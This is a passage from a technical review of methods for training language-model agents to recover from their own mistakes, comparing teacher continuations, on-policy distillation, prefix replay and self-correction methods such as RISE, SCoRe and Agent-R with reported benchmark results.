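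The 7-billion-parameter student learned from a 32-billion-parameter open model instead of Claude. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of issues, rose from 13.3% to 17%. On SWE-bench Verified, Lauffer and colleagues report a 14% relative improvement over training on complete teacher trajectories for this student and 13% for the larger one.

Masking changed the result by 41 issues, about twice as much as the choice between corrections and complete trajectories did. The student therefore gained little from seeing its own mistakes in the history if it also learned to reproduce its own turns.

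Training on its own turns seems to have made the student worse at following instructions, but no more likely to get stuck in loops. Among submitted fixes that failed, GPT-5 attributed 47% to not following instructions when the student had trained on its own turns, and 24% when it had not. Loops made up a similar share of the failures with no submission in both runs (52.5% and 53.7%).

Masking made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student. This may be because the student and its teacher had both learned from the same set of Claude trajectories, which could have made their turns more alike. Lauffer and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

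They also trained the student on trajectories it had written from start to finish, keeping only those that passed the tests. This did little or nothing for the smaller student and severely reduced the larger one's score. The tests check only the final code, so fine-tuning also trains the student to repeat any detours in an attempt that passed. Successful attempts are also likely to come from easier tasks, which may have contributed to the drop.

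A small share of repetitive trajectories did a surprising amount of harm. The filter removed trajectories with the same action three times in a row or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the larger student's corrections, about 45 trajectories, but keeping them lowered its score by 3.6 points. For the smaller student, 8.5% of trajectories were repetitive, and keeping them lowered its score from 17% to 11%, which is worse than with no further training.

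This filter may remove useful training data. When a teacher rescues a student from a long loop, the trajectory shows the student how to escape, but the filter discards it. In the yamllint transcript, the student looks at files more than 20 times in a row before Claude takes over and fixes the bug. By the stated rule, the filter should remove that trajectory, although Lauffer and colleagues present it as part of their training data. Removing such trajectories could help explain why loops remained so common after training.

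If long student histories are the ones that need correcting, later handovers should be more useful. Lauffer and colleagues trained the student on three equally sized sets of corrections, each mixed with the same number of complete teacher trajectories. The student solved 31.0% of issues after training on handovers at turns 0–6, 32.4% with turns 7–15 and 32.6% with turns 16–30. The earliest and latest handovers differed by only eight solved issues, and none of these small training sets improved much on the student's original 31.2%.

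### Results with turn-by-turn mixing

Li and colleagues trained smaller students, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model as the teacher. They also tested a single-handover version, in which the student acts for up to 40 turns before the teacher takes over. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they also trained on the teacher's answers for the student's part of the attempt. The scores are for 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified because the other 34 didn't run in their set-up.

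| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing did best with both students. It beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points at 8 billion, or 17 to 18 issues. It also beat the single handover by 2.8 and 2.5 points, but this doesn't show that it would beat the method of Lauffer and colleagues, who used different filters and targets.

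Mixing's advantage over SFT could come partly from having more data. SFT had only 684 trajectories because it used successful ones and the teacher solved few of the training tasks, whereas mixing could also use failed ones and collected up to 2,560. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with equal numbers of training samples, using the 4-billion-parameter student and 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. SFT peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%, while mixing reached 26%. More data doesn't seem to explain all of mixing's advantage, although 26% and 20% differ by only six issues.

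The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence about which method is better. GRPO, which rewards attempts that do better than other attempts at the same task, used only 293 tasks, while the other methods used 2,338. Its students also started out solving very few issues, so they had few successes to learn from.

Much of the improvement came from learning to submit a fix at all. The untrained 4-billion-parameter student submitted one for 52% of issues, compared with about 98% after SFT, on-policy distillation or mixing. The remaining differences are mostly in the quality of the fixes. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, attributed 20.3% of failed submissions to syntax or runtime errors after SFT, and 15.9% after mixing.

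Li and colleagues also report that after mixing, loops made up 22.7% of the failures with no submission, compared with 30.5% after SFT and 44.3% after on-policy distillation. But each student failed to submit only about 7 to 11 times in total, so one or two attempts could account for much of the gap.

### Tests on other kinds of task

Both sets of experiments used coding agents. Later work has tried teacher continuations in other settings and has mostly found that they help.

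*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares two ways to use a fixed teacher budget once a student has learned the basics from complete teacher trajectories. The teacher can either produce more complete trajectories or continue from points in the student's own attempts. The study tested both on searching Wikipedia to answer questions (HotpotQA), command-line tasks (OpenThoughts-TB-Dev) and household chores (ALFWorld).

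| Task | Maximum turns | Teacher turns per continuation | Gain over the best result from complete trajectories, in points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | up to 2 | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Command line | 32 | up to 3 | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | 50 | until the task ends | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The study picked these continuation lengths after comparing several on the test tasks, which may exaggerate the gains a little. Still, on command-line tasks, training on about 1,500 complete trajectories and 760 short continuations worked better than training on any set of complete trajectories alone, the largest of which had more than 15,000.

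Having the teacher continue for one turn is closest to DAgger's single answers, but a few turns worked better. On the command-line tasks, three teacher turns scored 7.8 points higher than one (interval 0.6 to 15.0) and raised the teacher cost by only 11%. The teacher has to process the student's history when it takes over, but it can reuse that work, so the next few turns add little to the cost. A single turn may also be too short to show the student how to recover from a mistake.

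On HotpotQA, letting the teacher continue for two turns worked as well as letting it continue to the end. Discarding failed continuations, as Lauffer and colleagues do, had an effect too small to distinguish from zero on HotpotQA and ALFWorld. The study couldn't test this filter on the command-line tasks, so it may still matter for coding.

The study also gives a fairer comparison with reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, training on short continuations brought a student to 50.4% accuracy in the equivalent of 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, including the teacher's compute time. Two versions of reinforcement learning took 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass that score from the same starting student. This shows that continuations take less compute to reach a given score, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would stop improving there.

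Lauffer and colleagues collected their corrections once, before training. As the student changes, the corrected histories become less like the ones it produces. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects new histories throughout training. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student improved in all five text-based environments tested, rising from 19% to 40% on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it went from almost no successes to 7.5%, while on-policy distillation left it at zero. Continuations can therefore help even when the student can't complete a task, because the teacher can show it the rest.

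On logic and mathematics puzzles, Wang and colleagues compared their method with a one-off collection like that of Lauffer and colleagues, to test whether fresh histories matter. Fresh histories did better, but each puzzle involved a single long answer, with no environment. On ScienceWorld, they compared fresh continuations with repeated training on a fixed set of complete teacher trajectories. The student trained on the fixed set was ahead for the first two passes and then stopped improving, while the student trained on fresh continuations kept improving and finished 13% ahead. The second student also received new teacher text on every pass, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage came from starting at its own histories.

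All the students in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most learned from a stronger model, which a leading model can't do. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) suggests an alternative for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The student works for up to 20 steps, and then the same model continues with written advice about the task. Gemini 3 Pro compiles this advice from the student's earlier successes and failures, covering what to aim for, which traps to avoid and how to tell when the task is complete. The student then trains on the successful continuations without seeing the advice.

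Over several rounds, this raised the scores of three models on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, from 24–33% to 53–58%. The training data also included trajectories from stronger models and the student's own complete successes, so the gains can't be attributed to the continuations alone. As in the work of Lauffer and colleagues, masking the student's steps before the handover gave better results than training on them. But later handovers were no better than early ones, with scores of 41.8% for handovers at steps 15–20 and 42.9% for steps 1–5. Using the full range from 1 to 20 gave 45.7%.

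### Do the students compound their mistakes less?

Higher scores alone are weak evidence that errors compound less. A gain that grew with task length would be better evidence, but the three environments in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* show no such pattern. The gain was largest on the command-line tasks, with up to 32 turns, and was not clearly above zero on ALFWorld, with up to 50 turns. The students and teachers also differed between environments, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of length.

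Li and colleagues tried to measure covariate shift more directly. They calculated how far the 4-billion-parameter student's token probabilities were from the teacher's (the reverse KL divergence) in 100 attempts the student made alone. During SFT, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. They interpret the rise under SFT as covariate shift.

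Overfitting could also explain this result, since SFT trained the student on the same 684 trajectories three times. If covariate shift were the cause, the SFT student should have matched the teacher well on the teacher's own histories, but the comparison covers only the student's histories. It also averages over whole attempts, so it can't show whether the student moves further from the teacher after a mistake.

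The best evidence that continuations teach something specific comes from a test in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents*. It used 142 tasks that the original model had failed. The original model started each task again, and after some steps the model being tested took over without any advice. The original 8-billion-parameter model completed 18.9% of the tasks when it took over from itself, while the version trained on continuations completed 39.2%. That version was also better at computer tasks in general, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. GUI-Owl-1.5, built on the same base model, had nearly the same overall score (52.4%, against 55.1% for the version trained on continuations) but completed only 28.2% of the tasks it took over.

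However, the model trained on continuations had an advantage in this test, because its training histories came from the original model and its successors. The result shows that practice with one model's mistakes helps the student handle that model's mistakes. After training, the student makes different mistakes, and the test doesn't show how well it recovers from those.

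## What if the teacher is unreliable after the student's mistakes?

On-policy distillation requires less of the teacher than DAgger does, because the student writes every turn and the teacher only assigns a probability to each of the student's tokens. These probabilities are useful only if the teacher is still reliable when the history contains the student's mistakes.

### How the teacher scores a token

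Suppose the student writes token y after history h, which includes what it has already written in the current turn. The token's score is

r = log π_T(y | h) − log π_θ(y | h)

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. The loss is the sum of −r · log π_θ(y | h) over the student's tokens, with r held constant during each update. Training therefore makes a token more likely if r is positive and less likely if r is negative.

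For example, the yamllint student has written "the fault must be in" and is choosing between two file names, which we can treat as single tokens. The student gives linter.py a probability of 0.6 and config.py 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The score is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 if the student writes linter.py and ln(0.9/0.4) = +0.81 if it writes config.py.

Weighted by how often the student writes each name, the average score is −0.75. With the sign reversed, this average is the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher:

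KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = Σ π_θ(y | h) · log[π_θ(y | h) / π_T(y | h)]

The *forward* KL divergence uses the teacher's probabilities as the weights instead, and SFT on the teacher's text minimises it. The choice of weights matters for rare actions because, under the student's weights, a student that almost never writes config.py almost never receives the positive score for writing it.

The scores also don't account for a token's effect on what comes later. In the full version of the objective, a token's update includes the scores of everything the student writes afterwards, so a bad edit is also penalized for the confusion that follows. Gui and colleagues explain that this makes updates very noisy, with a worst-case variance that grows with the fourth power of length, compared with the square when each token is scored separately. But with separate scoring, a bad edit is penalized only to the extent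 that the teacher gives it a low probability, however much damage it does.

Agarwal and colleagues brought this kind of training to language models in 2024, in a paper subtitled *Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes*. According to Gui and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab reported in October 2025 that the method matched the results of reinforcement learning at roughly a tenth of the cost. The saving comes from the teacher scoring every token, whereas a reward at the end of an attempt carries only a few bits of information. The saving also depends on having a better model to act as the teacher.

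### Does disagreement mean the teacher is wrong?

Teacher and student tend to disagree more over many turns. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's perplexity, which is high when the student writes tokens the teacher rarely would. It rose from turn to turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in KL divergence on ALFWorld, the household simulation. When they trained students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a 30-billion-parameter teacher's scores, the divergence grew during training and the success rate fell to nearly zero.

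Both papers conclude that the student's mistakes lead to histories where the teacher is unreliable. But high perplexity could also mean that the student is choosing worse actions and the teacher is right to rate them low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence could come from either model, but they treat both cases as the same problem, even though the student should learn more from the teacher when the teacher is right and less when it is wrong.

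The rise may also be partly because an ALFWorld attempt ends when it succeeds, so late turns come mostly from attempts that are going badly. This would fit Gui and colleagues' finding that the teacher's approval drops at the first wrong action rather than fading with every turn.

An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, suggests that the teacher is often right when it disagrees with the student. They kept both models fixed and let the teacher replace a single student action on ALFWorld, then had the student continue alone. The success rate rose from about 14% to 26% when the teacher replaced an action to which it gave low confidence, but only to 16% when it replaced one at a random step. Some of these low-confidence actions were probably the student's first mistakes, though, so the result doesn't show that the teacher is reliable after a long run of errors.

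### A bound with two terms

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, separate the two ways in which training can go wrong. Ideally, the student would learn the best possible next action at each history it reaches. In practice, it learns the teacher's action at whatever histories the training uses. Let d_t be the distribution of the student's own histories at turn t, and ρ_t the distribution of training histories. Then, averaged over tasks,

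|ideal loss − training loss| ≤ Σ_t [ 2B · TV(d_t, ρ_t) + E_ρ(ε_t) ]

B is the largest possible loss against the ideal action. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 40% of the student's histories at turn 10 contain an edit that never appears in the training histories, TV is at least 0.4. The last term is the teacher's average unreliability on the training histories. In that term, ε_t is the difference between the student's loss against the teacher and its loss against the ideal action.

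The proof first replaces the student's histories with the training histories, which changes the ideal loss by at most 2B · TV. It then replaces the ideal action with the teacher's, which changes the loss by at most the average of ε_t.

Ordinary on-policy distillation makes the first term zero, but the second may be large. Training on the teacher's histories should make the second term small but the first larger. Liao and colleagues conclude that the best choice may lie between the two.

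The bound supports this conclusion only if the teacher's error ε_t exceeds 2B at some histories. Switching away from the student's histories adds 2B · TV to the first term and can reduce the second by at most the largest value of ε_t times TV. ε_t cannot exceed 2B if the loss has the same upper limit against both targets, but it can with KL divergence, which has no upper limit when the teacher gives one of the student's tokens almost no chance. The bound also measures training loss rather than success at tasks, so choosing which histories to use requires experiments.

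### Replaying the teacher's histories

Liao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which every history comes from a recorded teacher trajectory. The student writes one turn and the teacher scores its tokens, but the action is never executed. Training therefore needs no tool calls, and each attempt takes at most a quarter of the usual time. The method samples early turns more often because the longer the teacher's history, the less likely the student is to have followed it. Each turn is 0.6 times as likely to be chosen as the one before, so turn 5 is chosen about an eighth as often as turn 1.

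They compared this with ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, where the model can run Python code, and on questions that require searching Wikipedia. The scores are average accuracies:

| Task | Teacher | Student | Student's own histories | Teacher's histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics | 8B | 4B | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Mathematics | 30B | 4B | 51.1% | 52.5% |
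| Mathematics | 30B | 8B | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1% | 39.0% |

Replay did slightly better on mathematics and equally well on search. When one student trained on both tasks, the two methods were again about equal. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains on mathematics to a wide gap between teacher and student, since the teacher should be least reliable on the student's histories when that gap is wide. But the gain was smaller with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, by far the strongest, than with the other two teachers. Better support comes from a test that kept the 8-billion-parameter teacher and changed only the model that produced the histories. The student did best with the teacher's own histories, and worse with those of larger or stronger models.

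With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, SFT on the same teacher trajectories reached 46.1% on mathematics, 11 points less than replay. Since both methods used the teacher's histories, practice with mistakes from earlier turns can't explain this gap. Most of the benefit of on-policy distillation here seems to come from scoring the student's own tokens within a turn. However, these tasks are fairly short, with at most 16 tool calls for mathematics and 4 for search, so errors had limited opportunity to build up between turns.

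### Four ways to limit the damage

Other methods let the student build its own histories but try to keep it from straying too far, or give less weight to the teacher's scores when it does.

TCOD limits the length of the student's attempts early in training. In one version, the student starts with a single turn and gets one more after every two updates. In the other, the student takes over from a recorded teacher trajectory near the end of the task, then takes over earlier as training goes on. By the end of training, the student does the whole task in both versions.

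STRIDE, the method of Gui and colleagues, averages the teacher's log probabilities over each turn, keeps a running total of these averages, and ends the attempt when the total falls below a threshold. The student still trains on the turn that triggered the stop. Its next attempt at the task reuses the opening turns that the teacher rated well, restarting from the weakest of them. The rule limits the length of an attempt even when the student makes no mistakes. At an average of −0.7 a turn, close to what Gui and colleagues measured, the total falls below a threshold of −2 on the third turn.

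In a third approach, the teacher steps in during the attempt. In Guided-OPD, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, the teacher takes whole turns chosen at random. It takes every turn at the start of training, and its share falls to none after 80% of training. The method uses reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's, so that the student also learns actions it would rarely try. This resembles the turn-by-turn mixing used to adapt DAgger, except that the teacher eventually stops taking turns. UOPD has the teacher intervene where it is most needed. The student proposes an action, and if the teacher's uncertainty about it is high compared with recent actions, the teacher's own action replaces it before it takes effect.

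*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the student in control but weights its turns differently. The teacher reads each turn and the environment's reply, then gives the turn a weight of 0 if acceptable, 0.5 if doubtful and 1 if clearly harmful. Failed tool calls automatically get 1. The method multiplies this weight by the teacher's confidence, measured as the average probability the teacher gives its most likely next token. A harmful turn with confidence 0.9 counts three times as much as a doubtful one with confidence 0.6.

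The main results, as success rates, are:

| Method | Student | Test | Ordinary on-policy distillation | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCOD, short attempts first | 3B | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| STRIDE, fastest setting | 4B | τ²-bench retail | 47.7% | 47.5%, with training 3.7 times faster |
| STRIDE, slower setting | 4B | τ²-bench retail | 47.7% | 48.3%, with training 2.3 times faster |
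| Guided-OPD | 1.7B | average of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| SAGE-OPD, 8B teacher | 1.7B | ALFWorld, new rooms | 61.9% | 70.2% |

For UOPD, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report a WebShop score up to 15.8% higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation, in relative terms.

These gains depend heavily on the baseline. In the TCOD experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 0.3% on ALFWorld with ordinary distillation and about 25% with TCOD. Li, Zheng and colleagues reached 23.6% with ordinary distillation, using a student of the same size and a similar teacher. Ordinary distillation therefore doesn't always fail so badly, and its performance may depend on training settings. When Gui and colleagues tested TCOD on τ²-bench retail, it scored 43.7%, below the 47.7% of ordinary distillation.

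SAGE-OPD's results are also uneven. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success in new ALFWorld rooms fell slightly, from 74.9% to 73.9%. A simpler version that used only the teacher's judgement of each turn reached 79.1%. Adding the confidence weight, which is meant to deal with an unreliable teacher, to this version lowered success in new rooms for three of the four teacher–student pairs. However, the weight also shrank the overall training signal, a side effect that the full method corrects. Overall, the evidence that the confidence weight helps is weak.

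### When the teacher is the same model with extra information

*Self-distillation* uses the same model as both student and teacher, so it doesn't need a stronger one. The teacher also sees something the student can't, such as the correct solution. Each token's score is the change in its log probability when the solution is added to the history. Ideally, the solution would make wrong steps less likely, so the scores would show where the student went wrong.

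Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) found in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* that they mostly don't. They had models attempt competition mathematics and logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and had other models mark the errors in the failed attempts. For each attempt, they measured how many standard deviations the teacher's scores in the 20 tokens after the first error differed from its scores after correct sentences.

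When given a correct solution to the puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher reacted no more strongly after errors than elsewhere (−0.17), and the student's tokens after errors became slightly more likely (+0.11). Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a model has to reason to find an error, comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, which it doesn't do when it only assigns probabilities to existing text.

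In one experiment, a model first wrote a critique that quoted the student's faulty sentence and explained what was wrong with it. When the teacher read a critique by GPT-5.2 instead of the solution, its reaction to errors rose to +0.75, and the student's tokens after errors became less likely (−0.62). The teacher's most likely next token was a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 24% of the positions examined after an error, compared with 5% when it had read the solution. The quotation mainly helped the teacher locate the error, while the explanation helped it shift probability away from the student's mistake.

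When the small model critiqued its own failed attempts, it pointed to within five sentences of a real error in only about 20% of them, compared with 57–67% for GPT-5.2. The teacher's reaction to errors was also much weaker (+0.16). The reaction was stronger when a 32-billion-parameter model critiqued itself (+0.47).

Better error signals did not clearly lead to better training. In a small experiment on 320 puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues added each kind of feedback to reinforcement learning and tested the students on larger puzzles. Solutions raised accuracy by 5.8 points and critiques by 5.5. Using both raised accuracy 3.9 points more than solutions alone, so critiques seem to contribute something that solutions don't. But scores can evidently help without showing where the errors are. Every critic had seen the correct solution, and each task called for a single answer, with no environment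 to act in, so it isn't clear how well this would work for an agent whose task has no known solution.

### Do these methods teach recovery?

To learn to recover, a student has to practise acting after its own mistakes and get useful feedback. Ordinary on-policy distillation provides the practice, but the feedback may not be enough. Suppose the yamllint student always follows its bad edit with another edit to linter.py. The teacher can give each new edit a negative score, but it can't reward undoing the first one if the student never tries that. The probability taken from the bad edits goes to whatever else the student was already likely to write. Some versions compare the two models' full distributions, so the student also learns which token the teacher prefers next, but it still has to produce the rest of the recovery itself. Guided-OPD and UOPD address this by having the teacher act.

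Two of the methods skip most of the practice at continuing from the student's own mistakes, with little loss in performance. In prefix replay, the student never faces the consequences of its own earlier turns, yet it performs as well as a student that does. STRIDE matches full training even though it usually discards what happens after the teacher's approval drops sharply. When Gui and colleagues let STRIDE restart from openings that contained the student's mistakes, training broke down, partly because the stopping rule then ended attempts almost immediately. This result therefore doesn't show that such openings are useless in general.

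The best evidence that practice matters comes from Guided-OPD. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that average success was 19.9% when the teacher's share of turns was reduced to zero during training, 16.1% when it stayed at a quarter, and 14.8% when it stayed at three quarters. Partial-credit scores rose with the teacher's share, which suggests that students whose teacher kept taking turns learned many of the right steps but were worse at finishing tasks alone. Li, Zheng and colleagues think these students never learned to recover without help. The students may also have had too little practice at completing tasks, with or without mistakes.

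A student's higher success rate could come from making fewer mistakes or from repairing more of them. The results of prefix replay and STRIDE suggest that on-policy distillation works mainly by making the first mistake less likely, at least on tasks of up to a few dozen turns. That lets a student complete longer tasks, but a student that hasn't learned to recover will still fail at its first serious mistake.

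## Does training on recovery trajectories teach models to recover?

Having a teacher take over from a struggling student is one of several ways to produce recovery trajectories. The methods differ in who makes the mistake, who corrects it, and whether the student is trained to reproduce the mistake as well as the correction.

### One trajectory, prepared four ways

Suppose the lesson for the yamllint student has three actions: a bad edit to linter.py, a command that undoes that edit after the tests fail, and the correct edit to config.py.

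| Source of the mistake | The bad edit | The undo and the fix | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, without masking | a script inserts it into a correct trajectory | the script adds the undo, and the fix was already there | bad edit, undo, fix |
| Script, with masking | as above | as above | undo, fix |
| Another model, with masking | an older student made it in a recorded attempt | a teacher writes both | undo, fix |
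| Current model, with masking | the student made it during this round of training | a teacher writes both, or the student finds them by trying several times | undo, fix |

Scripted mistakes are easy to produce and come with reliable corrections, but they may not resemble the student's own. Recorded mistakes are real but go out of date as the student improves. Mistakes from the current student fit it best, but new ones have to be collected as it changes.

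### Scripted mistakes in mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested training on scripted mistakes in computer-generated mathematics problems. Each solution works out one quantity per sentence, and a common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. A script inserted such false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back". It inserted one false start before each sentence with probability r, a second with probability r², and so on. At r = 0.5, this averages one false start per sentence.

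All the models were trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, so training with mistakes covered fewer problems. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, accuracy was 78% after error-free training and 94% after training with mistakes at r = 0.5. Average accuracy across all the tests rose from 91.8% to 97.5%. Masking the false starts made almost no difference (97.7%).

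The models could train on so many mistakes without learning to make them because the script chose its mistakes at random. Suppose two correct quantities and eight wrong ones could come next in a solution. At r = 0.5, each correct quantity comes next 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6% of the time, so a model that picks the most likely continuation still picks a correct one. An agent's own mistakes are less evenly spread. If the yamllint student nearly always makes the same edit to linter.py, that edit will be the most likely target in its unmasked trajectories. This may be why masking hardly mattered here but made a large difference for Lauffer and colleagues' bigger coding student.

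It isn't clear how much of the gain came from recovery. Ye and colleagues report final accuracy, not how often a model solves a problem after a false start of its own. With r = 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The inserted mistakes also mark quantities that can't be computed yet, which could help a model avoid false starts.

Ye and colleagues argue that correcting a mistake takes a skill beyond noticing it and trying again. As evidence, they took a model trained on error-free solutions, detected false starts from its internal activity, and made it retry whenever the detector fired. This raised accuracy on hard problems only from 78% to 80%. But the detector, though 99% accurate overall, caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes, and a perfect detector helped much more. The small gain may therefore be due more to poor detection than to a lack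 of correction skill.

These mistakes are also unusually easy to recover from, because the model goes back before it has calculated anything from the wrong quantity. A bad edit to linter.py, by contrast, affects every later test until the agent undoes it.

Ye and colleagues found it hard to teach a model to recover from mistakes after it had been trained on error-free solutions. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed, worked less well than training on mistakes from the start. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded, but took at least as much computation as training on mistakes from the start.

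### RISE: revising the model's own answers

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied DAgger's idea to repeated attempts at a mathematics problem. In its method, RISE, the student answers, receives a fixed prompt to correct itself, and answers again. For each history the student reaches, a better answer comes either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 attempts by the student. The student trains on these better answers, with its own earlier answers as context. Each round retrains the original model on the data from all rounds so far.

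A model that answers five times might do better simply because it has had more tries. Qu and colleagues therefore compared a majority vote over five successive answers, each written after reading the earlier ones, with a vote over five independent answers. These are the results after training, on grade-school problems:

| Student | Source of better answers | First answer | Vote over five successive answers | Vote over five independent answers |
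|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | stronger model | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | stronger model | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | the student itself | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

With a stronger model's help, the students learned to revise. Before training, Mistral gained 5.3 points from revising. After training, it gained 23.9 points, although its first answers barely improved. Llama 3, which learned from its own best answers, mostly got better at answering the first time. Its first-answer accuracy rose from 45.3% to 65.6%, while its gain from revising rose only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Independent answers also worked better than revised ones. Llama 3 had only one round of training, so more might have helped.

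### SCoRe: why fine-tuning on corrections fell short

In RISE, the student always reads a message asking for a correction, but an agent that has written a false diagnosis may get no such hint. Chen and colleagues report that research on long tasks repeatedly finds self-correction unreliable without outside feedback.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied this harder case. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved a competition mathematics problem, read an instruction saying that there might be an error, and wrote a second solution. Nothing told it whether the first one was right. They counted separately how often the second attempt fixed a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one, as shares of all problems:

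| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
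| The same, plus examples with both attempts right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When every training example corrects a wrong first answer, the model learns to change right answers too. Adding examples in which both attempts are right solves that problem, but the model then learns to leave wrong answers unchanged as well. In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*.

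They also found covariate shift. As fine-tuning on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training had changed the model's mistakes, so the corrections in the training pairs no longer matched them.

Using the student's current mistakes solves only the second problem. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the two attempts, both became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model could get a high reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its first answer or by learning to answer well the first time and then repeat that answer, and training tended towards the latter.

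Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for letting its first attempts drift from those of the original model (a KL penalty). The first attempts therefore keep containing mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out the usual penalties, is

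r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, and spoiling a right one costs the same amount. Without the first stage, the second attempt improved on the first by 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus by 2.6.

Kumar and colleagues describe SCoRe as improving self-correction by 15.6 points, because it turned an 11.2-point loss in accuracy between the first and second attempts into a 4.4-point gain. But 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The model trained with SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to fix, because its first attempts were more accurate. The share of wrong first attempts that were corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, so the model still failed to correct about six in seven of its mistakes.

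Recovery improved more clearly in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed about 17% of its wrong first attempts before training and 32% after. Both experiments allowed just one correction, and neither involved tools.

### Splicing failed and successful attempts

In agent tasks, a mistake can occur in the middle of a long attempt, so correcting it requires finding it first. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the student find it. The method collects successful and failed attempts using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches from the same starting point. The student then reads a failed attempt and identifies the first mistake it can recognise. Agent-R joins the failed attempt at that point to a successful branch from the same position. It uses the search only to collect training data.

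In the yamllint task, one branch might make a bad edit to linter.py while another opens config.py and succeeds. The spliced trajectory would contain the bad edit, then a switch to config.py. But the successful branch comes from a copy of the project without the bad edit. Unless the splice also undoes the edit, the trajectory will show a successful outcome that the agent couldn't have reached that way. This matters less for tasks such as searching, where a wrong step does little damage.

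The point where the two trajectories are joined also matters. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives a formula for Agent-R in which the trajectory switches to the successful branch just before the faulty action. That trajectory contains no mistake, so it could teach the student to avoid the mistake but not to recover from it. Yuan and colleagues' description, however, suggests that the mistake stays in the trajectory.

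Agent-R outperformed other methods by 5.59% across three interactive environments. That figure measures overall performance, so the gain could come from recovering from mistakes, making fewer of them, or both.

### Recovering from tool failures

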